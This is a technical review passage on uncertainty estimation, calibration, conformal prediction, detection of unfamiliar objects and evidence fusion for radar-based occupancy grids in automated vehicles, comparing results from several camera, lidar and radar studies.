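The share of a detector's flags that are correct, called its precision, depends on how rare the unfamiliar cells are, whereas AUROC and FPR95 do not. Suppose 12 of the 40,000 cells contain an unfamiliar object, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags about 11 of the 12, along with 1,999 of the 39,988 ordinary cells, so only 0.57% of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.03%. If 1,200 cells were unfamiliar, 37% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Precision and AUPR therefore cannot be compared between datasets with different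 shares of unfamiliar cells.

Yu and colleagues' results show how far the measures can diverge. The table gives the scores of one type of camera network on nuScenes. The test with unfamiliar objects used motorcycles as the unfamiliar class.

| Task and uncertainty measure | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong cells, softmax entropy | 0.949 | 0.325 | 21.3% |
| Finding motorcycles, softmax entropy | 0.728 | 0.0006 | 82.4% |
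| Finding motorcycles, evidential network trained to be uncertain about bicycles | 0.928 | 0.269 | 24.4% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.728 seems mediocre, but its AUPR is so low that almost all its alarms would be false. The evidential network does much better, partly because bicycles resemble motorcycles. Yet in a grid with 12 unfamiliar cells, an FPR95 (the false positive rate when 95% of unfamiliar cells are detected) of 24.4% would still mean about 9,800 false alarms. AUPR can still look acceptable because it also includes precision at higher thresholds, where more of the alarms are correct but the detector misses most of the object.

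Test results also depend on the size of the area being scored. *OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) measured uncertainty in a camera network for 3D occupancy by how common its features were in the training data. The average uncertainty of a scene distinguished clean images from artificially degraded ones, for example with snow or a missing camera, with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for an ensemble of five networks. When only the front camera was degraded and regions of the scene were scored, the AUROCs fell to 0.58 and 0.55 respectively, and the FPR95 was about 94% for both methods. Recognising that a scene is unusual is evidently much easier than locating the problem. Heidrich and colleagues point out that driving research has no dataset with unfamiliar inputs labelled voxel by voxel.

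### Counting objects and drives

All these scores look more precise than they are if engineers treat every cell as a separate test. The row of posts fills 12 cells, so in 3 seconds at 10 frames per second, the radar records 360 cells. But these cells show the same posts from nearly the same position, so the network will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong.

Suppose a test contains 20 such objects, and the uncertainty alarm catches every cell of 18 and none of the other 2. It has then caught 90% of the 7,200 cells. The standard error would be 0.35 percentage points if the cells were independent, but it is 6.7 points if only the objects are. Even the objects may not be independent if they all come from the same rainy drive. A claim about rare failures needs far more than 20 encounters.

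Engineers should therefore report how many different objects the alarm caught, and calculate margins of error by drawing whole drives, rather than cells, at random from the test set. They should also give separate scores for each weather condition. In an early large benchmark, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) examined how accuracy and calibration change when the test data differs from the training data.

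### Correcting confidence after training

Engineers can improve the calibration of a trained network without retraining it. Temperature scaling, which *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls arguably the most common method, divides all the scores by a number *T* before the softmax. With *T* = 2, scores of 3 for free, 1 for occupied and 0 for unknown give shares of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, instead of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label does not change. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labelled data. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

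A single value of *T* cannot correct errors in opposite directions. If the network is overconfident about moving objects and underconfident about free space, any change to *T* improves one and worsens the other. Raising *T* does not solve the problem with the posts either, since *T* = 2 lowers a free share of 0.99 only to 0.91.

Histogram binning is more flexible. Engineers sort the held-out cells into bins by their occupied share, then replace the shares in each bin with the fraction of its cells that are actually occupied. If 400 of 1,000 cells with shares between 0.2 and 0.3 are occupied, every later cell in that range gets 0.4. Patel and colleagues prefer binning because its calibration error can be measured reliably, whereas tests tend to underestimate the error that remains after scaling. However, binning can change labels and make them less accurate, and it needs many examples of each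 class. If a class fills 12 of 40,000 cells, a random sample of 1,000 cells contains an average of 0.3 cells from that class.

Patel and colleagues therefore place the edges of the bins where they preserve the most information about the label, and let classes of similar frequency share bins. On ImageNet, this lowered the calibration error by up to 66% compared with the baseline. Sharing bins makes the estimates more stable but assumes that the classes have similar errors, which may not be true of pedestrians and posts. Patel later applied calibration methods to car radar, where overconfidence is also a problem, in *Improving automotive radar spectra object classification using deep learning* (2022).

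Neither method guarantees anything about an individual cell, and both assume that the vehicle will meet the same conditions as in the held-out data. Heidrich and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions differ. They tried both a fixed temperature and one that changes with the uncertainty of the scene.

| Camera network | ECE, clean | ECE, degraded | Log loss, clean | Log loss, degraded |
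|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, uncorrected | 5.8% | 6.5% | 0.358 | 0.461 |
| With uncertainty module, fixed temperature | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.233 | 0.288 |
| With uncertainty module, adapted temperature | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.232 | 0.282 |

The fixed temperature still helped on degraded images, but the error was about a quarter higher than on clean ones. Adapting the temperature halved the ECE on degraded images but reduced log loss by only 2%, so the improvement is smaller than the ECE suggests. The figures are also averages over all voxels, most of which are empty, so they do not show whether confidence near obstacles improved.

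### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each cell a set of possible labels instead of a corrected probability. It guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, for example 90%, however poor the network is. Su, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *α-OCC*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Take *N* labelled examples that the network did not see in training, and give each the score 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of its true class.
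2. For an error rate α, find the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in ascending order. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 90th.
3. For each new cell, include every label whose score does not exceed that threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every label with a share of at least 0.2. A cell with shares of 0.46 for free, 0.44 for occupied and 0.10 for unknown gets the set "free or occupied", and a planner can treat it as possibly occupied. The guarantee holds because the new cell's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it is sorted with the 99 others, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest of those 99.

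This argument requires the examples and the new cell to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Cells from one drive are not exchangeable with cells from another road or season. The guarantee also holds only on average across cells. If a tenth of the cells are wet, sets that contain the true label in 92% of dry cells and 72% of wet ones meet the 90% target. At the posts, where the free share is 0.99, the set wrongly contains only "free", but the target can still be met with errors in up to 10% of the cells, or 4,000 in this grid.

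Mahajan, Raghavan and Johansson (2026) note in *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* that only 5% of the area in their simulated building is occupied, so a map marking everything free is about 95% accurate. Such a map would meet a 90% target while showing no walls.

One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each class, so that the guarantee also holds for people and cyclists. In Su and colleagues' camera dataset, people make up only 0.007% of the voxels, and the network often gives "person" a tiny share of the probability in those voxels. A threshold loose enough to include them also adds "person" to the sets of many empty voxels. Su and colleagues warn that these extra labels could obstruct the vehicle, so they first decide which voxels count as occupied and give only those a set of labels. This made the sets up to 92% smaller than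 with the standard method.

The guarantee only limits errors to a chosen rate, which may be high. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) notes that conformal prediction can certify a model's limits but not overcome them. Su and colleagues, for example, set each class's permitted error rate at 86% of the network's original one, so a class that the network misses 80% of the time may still be missed 69% of the time. In one test, they raised the share of person voxels marked as occupied from 21% to 30%, which still left about 70% missed and lowered the overall IoU for occupied voxels from 45.9% to 44.4%.

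### Conformal maps in 2025 and 2026

Recent work adapts the method to maps and to data that is not exchangeable. Mahajan and colleagues simulated five robots with lidar that combine their evidence about each location. Instead of exchangeability, the proof assumes that conditions stay roughly constant for short periods and that each robot's own error rate stays within a known limit. The label sets contained the true label in 98% to 99% of cases, against a target of 80%, but an undecided location gets both labels, which always counts as correct. When each robot communicated with only two others, it reached a decision for 44% of the test locations. With all five connected, this rose to 85%, and the locations still undecided were mainly along the edges of obstacles, where a decision matters most for planning.

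*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts a whole environment as one example, so it doesn't have to treat neighbouring cells as independent. Each environment's score is the worst error in any observed cell, at any time and on any of the paths tested. The guarantee therefore covers all the observed cells of a new environment at once, which is much stronger than a guarantee on the average over cells. It also requires more data, since a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 labelled environments. Because a single bad cell can determine an environment's score, the prediction sets can become so large that the robot finds no safe path and has to explore further.

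*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) similarly calibrates whole trajectories of moving objects. If a required prediction is missing, it treats the entire plane as possibly occupied. Its guarantee applies across similar trajectories, not to a particular scene.

*VoxSAOR* (2026) lists several other studies that apply calibration or conformal prediction to 3D occupancy. The conformal studies described here use cameras or lidar, and radar would violate one of their assumptions more often. Sundarsingh and colleagues assume that every object within range produces a measurement, and they treat cells without a measurement as free. They state that the guarantee does not cover objects the sensor fails to detect. With radar, that could be a pedestrian whose echo fell below the detection threshold.

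## How do these networks behave on objects they were not trained on?

Radar networks tend to make confident predictions for unfamiliar objects, and an uncertainty estimate that detects ordinary errors well can miss almost all of these objects. The direct evidence from car radar comes from classifiers, which label objects that have already been located. The most comparable tests on grids use cameras, and the newest use lidar.

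### Radar classifiers in a changed scene

In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021), Patel, Beluch and colleagues trained networks on small patches of radar spectra, which are dense maps of signal power over distance and angle. Each patch shows one object, so the network doesn't have to find the object or segment a grid. The seven classes were car, construction barrier, motorbike, baby carriage, bicycle, pedestrian and stop sign. The objects stood still while the car carrying the radar drove among them, at distances of up to 30 m.

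The researchers trained ten networks from different starting weights on about 192,000 patches and tested them in two scenes. The familiar scene was the one used for training, but the test data came from separate runs. In the changed scene, the same kinds of object stood in different places and the car took different routes. Some of the cars, bicycles, motorbikes and pedestrians were also new.

Accuracy fell from 81.7% in the familiar scene to 59.4% in the changed one, but the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers did not fall. The table shows this confidence and the calibration error, with and without three recalibration methods.

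| Correction | Familiar scene: calibration error | Familiar scene: confidence when wrong | Changed scene: calibration error | Changed scene: confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 0.82 | 30.7% | 0.85 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.4% | 0.70 | 22.4% | 0.74 |
| Binning | 1.1% | 0.61 | 15.5% | 0.66 |
| Gaussian process | 1.9% | 0.59 | 13.4% | 0.62 |

If the 30.7% calibration error is all overconfidence, as the reliability diagram suggests, average confidence in the changed scene was about 90%. Correct answers would then have had an average confidence of about 94%, compared with 85% for wrong ones, so a confidence threshold would do little to separate them.

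All three methods learned their corrections from recordings of the familiar scene. Binning removed nine tenths of the calibration error there but only half in the changed scene. The Gaussian process did best in the changed scene, but it needs several random passes, and Patel and colleagues consider it too slow for real-time use.

They also disturbed the spectra artificially at three levels of severity. Accuracy averaged 75.9%, 51.3% and 37.3% respectively, while confidence stayed high. They caution that these disturbances do not accurately simulate real faults.

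The last test used five objects from outside the seven classes, ranging from metal objects to sandbags and concrete blocks. Ideally, a network would give each class a confidence of about 0.14, or at least give the most similar class a low one. Instead, the networks gave one class very high confidence, which the Gaussian process lowered considerably. The test shows that radar networks can be overconfident on unfamiliar objects, but not how many of these objects an alarm would catch. Patel and colleagues plot the confidences but give no detection rate, and five objects would be too few to estimate one.

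### Softer labels for faint echoes

Part of the overconfidence comes from the training labels, which give the true class a share of 1 however faint the echo is. At 35 m, a stop sign leaves a single small peak close to the noise, and a pedestrian or a distant car can produce a similar peak. In a follow-up study, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, therefore took a share ε away from the true class and spread it over all the classes:

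ε = 1 − exp(−0.5*r*)

Here *r* rises from 0 for the nearest training object to 1 for the farthest, where ε is 0.39. If the seven classes are equally common, the label for the farthest object gives the true class a share of 0.66 and each of the others 0.06. A second version uses echo strength instead of distance, so the weakest echoes get the softest labels.

The second version lowered the calibration error in a changed scene from 22.7% to 3.6%, and the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.67 to 0.45. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 53.5%. These figures cannot be compared with the first study's because the new recordings include objects up to 43 m away.

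This is a large improvement for ambiguous echoes, but the follow-up includes no unknown objects, and the method may not help with all of them. The softer labels train the network to be less confident when an echo is weak. A metal ladder lying on the road may return a strong echo, so the network would probably be confident about it even if the training data contained no ladders.

### Radar systems that can reject an object

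Novelty detection lets a classifier label an object as belonging to none of its classes. *Radar-based Road User Classification and Novelty Detection with Recurrent Neural Network Ensembles* (2019), by Scheiner, Appenrodt and colleagues, was an early attempt at this with car radar. For each of six classes, including pedestrian, bike, car and truck, one network estimates the probability that an object belongs to that class. If no probability reaches 0.55, the system assigns the object to a "hidden class".

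The unfamiliar road users in the test included motorcyclists, scooters, wheelchair users, cable cars and dogs. The system recognised 29% of these samples as unfamiliar, while its average score on the six known classes fell only from 91.5% to 90.8%. The 29% may be optimistic, because the researchers used about half of the unfamiliar samples to choose the threshold, and developers would not have such samples in advance for the unfamiliar objects a car meets on the road.

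The system mostly mistook the unfamiliar road users for pedestrians or groups of pedestrians. This error is relatively harmless, since a car that stops for a pedestrian also stops for a wheelchair user. A grid network can make a similar error, such as labelling a fallen load as a wall. It can also make a dangerous one by labelling the load as free space, which a classifier cannot do if it receives only objects that have already been located.

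Later radar studies have reported much better results on an easier problem. *MCROOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) uses a short-range 60 GHz radar to distinguish people from other moving objects. Its network is trained to reconstruct radar images of people, and images it reconstructs badly are classed as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.97 for people sitting and walking and 0.92 for people standing. *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar* (2023) describes a similar detector for walking people and sets the threshold using only familiar data, as a carmaker would have to.

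These results are unlikely to carry over to a road. The familiar data contains only people, whose movements leave a distinctive pattern in the radar image. In a car, the radar system also has to treat vehicles, walls, vegetation and much else as familiar. Debris usually lies still, so it has no movement pattern of its own.

In car radar, "anomaly detection" often means finding ghost returns and clutter rather than unfamiliar objects. The radar part of the survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) deals largely with ghost returns, and *Anomaly Detection in Radar Data Using PointNets* (Griebel, Authaler and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to find ghosts and clutter. Such a filter could mistake the returns from unfamiliar debris for clutter and delete them.

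### Camera grids with motorcycles and deer

Yu and colleagues provide the closest evidence for grids, although their networks use cameras. They compared five uncertainty methods on three network designs and three datasets, two of real traffic (nuScenes and Lyft) and one from the driving simulator CARLA. In the main task, the network labels each cell as vehicle or background. For nuScenes and CARLA, the grid has 200 by 200 cells, each 50 cm wide.

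To test the networks on unfamiliar objects, the researchers removed all frames with motorcycles from the real nuScenes training recordings and used such frames for testing. Motorcycles fill about 0.02% of the nuScenes test cells, or eight cells per grid. In the CARLA simulator, the researchers added deer to the test scenes.

Two of the methods can also train the network to treat other unusual objects as unfamiliar. These stand-ins were bicycles in nuScenes, and bears, horses, cows and elephants in CARLA. The table gives results for the Lift-Splat-Shoot design. Energy is a score based on the size of the network's raw outputs, whereas softmax entropy uses only the share of probability given to each class.

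| Method | Wrong cells (AUROC) | Deer (AUROC) | Motorcycles (AUROC) | Motorcycles (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.909 | 0.693 | 0.584 | 79.9% |
| Energy | 0.909 | 0.683 | 0.602 | 79.4% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.933 | 0.488 | 0.385 | 97.9% |
| Dropout, ten passes | 0.905 | 0.441 | 0.411 | 97.5% |
| Evidential network | 0.819 | 0.620 | 0.717 | 79.1% |
| Energy, with stand-ins | 0.949 | 0.897 | 0.774 | 40.8% |
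| Yu and colleagues' evidential network, with stand-ins | 0.911 | 0.960 | 0.929 | 21.9% |

Among the methods without stand-ins, the ensemble was the best at finding misclassified cells but the worst at finding motorcycles. Its AUROC for motorcycles was 0.385, which is worse than chance, so a motorcycle cell usually got a lower uncertainty than a familiar one. With a different training loss, the ensemble reached 0.537, still close to chance. The ensemble's score for unfamiliar objects was the variance between its three networks, which is small if all three confidently label a motorcycle as background.

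This result matters for the Aptiv radar network because that network also estimates uncertainty from variation between sampled outputs, and its precision curves test only ordinary errors.

Training on stand-ins made by far the largest difference. On nuScenes, it raised the best AUPR from 0.00075 to 0.335. But stand-ins can't be chosen to match an object that nobody expects, so Yu and colleagues tried a less similar pairing. With traffic cones, movable objects and motorcycles as stand-ins and barriers as the unfamiliar objects, the AUPR fell to 0.215. They attribute the drop to the lower similarity, though barriers may also be harder to detect than motorcycles for other reasons.

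Training with stand-ins can also make the ordinary labels less accurate. When the researchers raised the weight of the stand-ins in training from 0.001 to 0.1, the false-positive rate for motorcycles fell from 41% to 23%, but the IoU for vehicles also fell, from 36% to 26%.

A further experiment estimated uncertainty in the camera images first and then projected it onto the ground grid, using the correct positions from the simulator. The AUPR for animals was 47% in the images but only 7% on the grid. This is probably because the uncertain area in the image extends beyond the animal, and the projection stretches it across many cells. Radar avoids this distortion because it measures distance directly, but it measures angle poorly, so its uncertain areas may spread sideways instead.

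Training with examples of unfamiliar objects also helped in tests on ordinary camera images. On the RoadAnomaly dataset, Kim and colleagues report that softmax entropy and dropout each wrongly flagged about 73% of familiar pixels when they caught 95% of the unfamiliar ones. For two methods trained with such examples, the rate was about 18%.

### Lidar without examples of unfamiliar objects

A carmaker without suitable stand-ins has to rely on what the network learned from familiar objects. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, developed a method of this type. It treats each lidar scan as an image and works in four steps:

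1. A network computes 32 features for each pixel.
2. Two Gaussians describe the features of each class. Their means and variances are themselves probability distributions, estimated from the training data.
3. For a new scan, the software draws 20 sets of means and variances. In each set, the class with the highest density at the pixel's features gets one vote.
4. The entropy of the votes is the epistemic uncertainty.

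They tested it on a group of SemanticKITTI objects, such as rubbish bins, placards and animals, that belong to none of the 19 training classes.

| Method | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.704 | 0.109 | 76.0% |
| Dropout | 0.736 | 0.137 | 75.9% |
| Ensemble | 0.730 | 0.161 | 76.5% |
| Gaussians without sampling | 0.876 | 0.261 | 48.8% |
| Gaussians with 20 samples | 0.911 | 0.377 | 40.1% |

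The method clearly outperforms ensembles and dropout. Describing the features with Gaussians accounts for most of the gain in AUROC, and the sampling adds a smaller improvement. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner argue that the entropy of an ensemble's average output does not distinguish unfamiliar objects from ambiguous boundaries. In one scene, the ensemble missed a placard and instead flagged the border between pavement and vegetation.

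Despite an AUROC of 0.911, catching 95% of the unfamiliar pixels would mean also flagging 40% of the familiar ones. These false alarms include fences, poles and cyclists. A false alarm on a pole does little harm if the planner already avoids the pole, but it makes the alarm less useful for identifying new objects. The votes also record only which class wins, not how well it fits, so an object far from every class gets an uncertainty of 0 if the same class is always the closest match.

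### Real debris in front of a lidar

The unfamiliar objects in SemanticKITTI are a weak test because they also appear, without usable labels, in the training scans. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* by placing objects such as chairs, buckets and a surfboard on real roads, after checking that their training data contained nothing similar. They recorded 68 such sequences with a 128-beam lidar and added two with debris they found while driving.

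The networks often gave unfamiliar objects a label from training with high confidence. One network labelled a chair as a vehicle, and large objects were often labelled as pedestrians or vehicles. Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that the familiar surroundings contribute to the errors.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show an armchair that an ordinary network labelled as road, the lidar equivalent of labelling an obstacle as free space. To address this, they add artificial debris to training scans. The software picks a patch of road, raises some of its points in a smooth random pattern, and labels the largest resulting bump as unfamiliar. Another part of the network learns the typical pattern of outputs for each class and adjusts the alarm for unfamiliar objects accordingly, because rare classes such as bicycles otherwise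 cause many false alarms.

The table compares this method with three simpler ones on the STU test set.

| Method | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three | 0.867 | 0.052 | 58.1% | 16.8% |
| Dropout, 50 passes | 0.615 | 0.001 | 82.4% | 2.3% |
| Largest raw score | 0.845 | 0.010 | 81.5% | 26.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 0.993 | 0.613 | 3.3% | 25.6% |

The scores for individual points improved greatly. A scan has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to debris, so even a false-positive rate of 3.3% means about 3,300 false positives, compared with 58,000 for the ensemble.

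Li and colleagues' method still found only about a quarter of the objects, no more than the simplest method. This figure understates its performance, because an object counts as found only if the flagged and true areas overlap by at least 50%, and a planner could respond to a rougher detection. The object scores also imply that Li and colleagues' method produced about 1.5 false objects for each one it found, compared with almost 90 for the simplest method.

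Most of the STU objects lie on the road, so the artificial bumps resemble the test objects. A load hanging from a truck and a chain across an entrance would be harder cases. The method is also difficult to transfer to radar. A 3D radar does not measure height, so raising the points would not change its data. For a 4D radar, the software would also have to simulate how strongly the debris reflects and which ghost returns it causes.

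### Objects that leave no usable return

Most of these tests begin after the sensor has detected the object. Patel and colleagues crop the patch around each object before classifying it. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner exclude pixels without a lidar return, and Nekrasov and colleagues count only objects with at least five points and within 50 m. These choices make sense for comparing methods, but they leave out objects the sensor fails to detect, which is the case that matters most for radar.

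Some methods also exclude empty cells when detecting anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) describes a detector for 3D grids that gives the lowest anomaly score to every voxel the network labels empty. This prevents false alarms in empty space, which fills most of the grid, but if the network labels debris as empty, the detector cannot flag it. A radar detector with the same rule would ignore cells labelled free, where a missed obstacle is most dangerous. Yu and colleagues' benchmark is closer to the real problem because it also scores background cells.

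Missing returns are common in radar. *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024) describes a network that replaces the usual detection threshold and learns from lidar which echoes to keep. Even this network detected only 62% of what the lidar measured, and 50% without speed information. These figures cover all kinds of surface, so the rate for small debris may be quite different.

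Debris is probably harder to segment than the average object. According to *Automatic Labelling & Semantic Segmentation with 4D Radar Tensors*, radar segmentation works better for nearby and moving objects, and the network in that study labelled some parked bicycles as vehicles. Debris is usually stationary, and a vehicle at high speed has to detect it from far away.

An uncertainty alarm can flag an unfamiliar object only in scans where the radar receives a return from it. Suppose a plastic crate produces a return in 60% of scans, and the alarm flags 80% of those returns as unfamiliar. The alarm then goes off in only 48% of scans. A better uncertainty method could raise this to 60% at most. Going beyond that would require a more sensitive radar, a different viewpoint or another sensor. More scans help if the returns come and go at random, but not if the crate's shape reflects the signal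 away from the radar throughout the approach.

Patel and colleagues measured overconfidence directly on radar, and their finding agrees with the camera and lidar results. Ensembles and dropout performed poorly on unfamiliar objects, which is a reason to test them on radar before relying on them. The detection rates do not transfer to radar, because they depend on the sensor, the objects and the training data. In their September 2026 review, Wu and colleagues still list evaluating uncertainty as a task for future research on 4D radar.

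### Unusual objects in real crashes

Nekrasov and colleagues cite figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research organisation, showing that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes each year from 2011 to 2014. These crashes caused about 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year. The figures cover traffic in general, at a time when nearly all cars had human drivers, so they don't measure how often a network fails to recognise debris.

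Yu and colleagues mention the fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, when an automated Uber test car failed to correctly identify a pedestrian crossing the road at night, away from a crosswalk. Pedestrians are a familiar class, so this crash illustrates an unusual situation rather than an unknown object. The car also carried cameras and lidar, so the crash does not isolate radar's contribution.

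## How should a vehicle use the uncertainty?

A planner rarely acts on a single network output. The software first combines the output with earlier frames and with data from other sensors, and either step can turn a doubtful label into a confident one. The planner then chooses a speed and a path based on the result.

### Combining frames

Software usually combines frames by adding the logarithms of their odds. *Confidence-rich grid mapping* (2020) gives the standard update for each cell:

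new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the current output − log-odds of the prior

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the prior is the probability of occupancy before any measurement. With a prior of 0.5, the last term is zero. Suppose five frames each give a cell a 0.2 probability of being occupied, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying the five odds gives a combined probability of about 0.001. That result is correct if the five outputs are independent. If all five repeat one error, the last four add no information and the probability should still be 0.2.

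The prior also matters. If only 10% of cells are occupied in general, an output of 0.2 is evidence for an obstacle, and five independent frames with that output raise the probability to 0.87. Software that omits the prior term would instead lower it to 0.001.

Radar errors such as guardrail ghosts often repeat because the scene changes little between frames, and the network adds repeated errors too. *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping* (Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein, 2020) compares a network with a ray-tracing rule, which updates only the cells between the radar and a return. The network also fills in areas far from any return, in much the same way in every frame. In the paper's maps, a slight bias towards "occupied" built up in hidden areas until the map was wrong.

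Evidence masses for free (*f*), occupied (*o*) and unknown (*u*) have the same problem. Dempster's rule combines two sets of masses as follows:

- The conflict is *K* = *f*₁*o*₂ + *o*₁*f*₂.
- The new free mass is (*f*₁*f*₂ + *f*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*f*₂)/(1 − *K*), and the occupied mass follows the same pattern.
- The new unknown mass is *u*₁*u*₂/(1 − *K*).

The table shows what happens when a network gives the same hesitant output in every frame.

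| Frames combined | Free | Occupied | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

At ten frames per second, a cell that was mostly unknown becomes almost certainly free within a second, even if the radar never received an echo from it.

To address this, Bauer and colleagues limit how far the network's outputs alone can reduce a cell's unknown mass. They also give an output less weight when it adds less to the map. With a limit of 0.3, an output with an unknown mass of 0.5 counts almost fully in a cell whose unknown mass is 0.9, at about a fifth in a cell at 0.52, and not at all in a cell at 0.5 or below. Only the ray-tracing rule, which uses actual returns, can reduce a cell's unknown mass below the limit. The planner can therefore distinguish cells the radar has confirmed from those the network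 has only estimated.

For the network's outputs, they replace Dempster's rule with Yager's, which adds the conflicting mass to the unknown mass. Suppose the map has 0.6 for free and 0.4 for unknown, and a new output has 0.6 for occupied and 0.4 for unknown. Dempster's rule lowers the unknown mass to 0.25, while Yager's raises it to 0.52.

They tested the method on nuScenes, using a lidar map as the reference.

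| Source of the radar map | IoU free | IoU occupied | IoU unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, Dempster's rule | 61.8% | 2.1% | 11.1% |
| Network, with limit and reduced weights | 71.6% | 4.8% | 46.2% |
| Ray tracing only | 76.7% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| Network and ray tracing combined | 76.9% | 5.4% | 45.7% |

The remedy clearly fixes the accumulation, but the combined map marks obstacles no better than ray tracing alone. Its advantage is that it covers areas the rays have not reached yet.

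Another remedy is to discount old evidence. If the software halves the old log-odds before each update, a repeated output of 0.2 never lowers the probability below about 0.06. However, the map also loses correct evidence about an object that returns an echo only occasionally.

A second cue can help if it does not fail in the same cases. A truck driving alongside has a radial speed near zero in frame after frame, so a filter that relies on speed may treat it as stationary. The filter in *Dual-Weight Particle Filter for Radar-Based Dynamic Bayesian Grid Maps* (Ronecker, Stolz and Watzenig, 2023) therefore scores each possible motion twice, once by position alone and once with speed, and keeps the higher score. In a simulated motorway scene, it tracked vehicles 63% of the time, compared with 34% using position alone and 40% using speed.

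Whichever remedy they choose, engineers should check the calibration of the accumulated map as well as that of single frames, because a network that is well calibrated in every frame can still produce a badly overconfident map.

### Combining sensors

Radar and camera errors are more likely to be independent than errors in successive radar frames, because ghost detections affect radar and darkness affects cameras. Multiplying the two sensors' odds therefore makes more sense than multiplying odds from successive radar frames, but it gives the most influence to the sensor with the most extreme output, even if that sensor is wrong.

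Suppose a pedestrian is standing in a cell. The camera network gives the cell a 0.9 probability of being occupied, but the radar network has received no echo and gives it 0.01. With a prior of 0.5, the combined probability is 0.08, and the cell is labeled "free". This happens because the radar's odds are 99 to 1 against the cell being occupied, while the camera's are only 9 to 1 in favor. If tests show that 30% of the cells with this radar output are occupied, a calibrated radar network would give 0.3, and the combined probability would be 0.79. If the networks used evidence masses instead of probabilities, the radar network could assign all its mass to "unknown", which would leave the camera's masses unchanged.

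*YOdar* (Kowol, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) describes an early camera and radar system in which a model learns how far to trust each sensor. The camera network proposes many possible vehicles, including doubtful ones. The radar network divides the same view into 160 vertical slices and gives each a probability of containing a vehicle. A third model accepts or rejects each proposal based on nine values, including the camera's score and the mean and spread of the radar's probabilities.

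On 1,006 night-time frames from nuScenes, the mean average precision, which combines precision and recall, was 31.4% for the camera, 7.9% for the radar and 39.4% for both together. When Kowol and colleagues adjusted the camera network to find about as many vehicles as the combined system, it produced 1,024 false detections, while the combined system produced 449. Even a weak radar network is evidently useful if its output is weighted correctly. But the third model only evaluates the camera's proposals, so it cannot add a vehicle that only the radar detected.

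Newer systems estimate the weights inside the network:

- Peng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ELMAR*, use the disagreement between lidar and 4D radar as the uncertainty. During training, objects on which the two sensors disagree count for less. This raised the mean average precision from 70.6% to 73.9% on a Dutch urban dataset. The method compares matched pairs of detections, so it has no disagreement to measure for an object that one sensor missed, and two sensors can also agree on an error.
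- Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, add a camera to lidar and 4D radar and estimate the reliability of each part of the image. The map of reliability learns from labels that mark whole images as clean, partly obscured or fully obscured.
- *CRUISE* (2026) weights camera, lidar and radar by their uncertainty and by the variance between them.
- Bergasa (2025), in *CaR1*, balances camera and radar adaptively to label vehicles on a top-down grid, the output closest to a radar occupancy grid.

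Park and colleagues also tested simpler versions. Adding the camera without judging its reliability helped little in bad weather and sometimes lowered accuracy. A confidence map that the network learned only from detection errors could also do harm, so a number that a network uses as a weight does not necessarily measure reliability. Training directly on reliability raised average precision by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone.

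*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in five camera-radar systems. When the camera image was poor, the combined result became much worse, even though the radar data was intact. The systems relied mainly on the camera and had not learned to switch to radar. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability separately, checking the sensors against each other and falling back on the intact one.

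Richter (2022) warns in *Multi-Sensor Environment Perception for Automated Vehicles with Semantic Evidential Grid Maps* that combining sensors does not necessarily improve a map. On grids from lidar and a stereo camera, weighting each sensor's evidence resolved conflicts better than the usual combination rules did.

### When should the vehicle brake?

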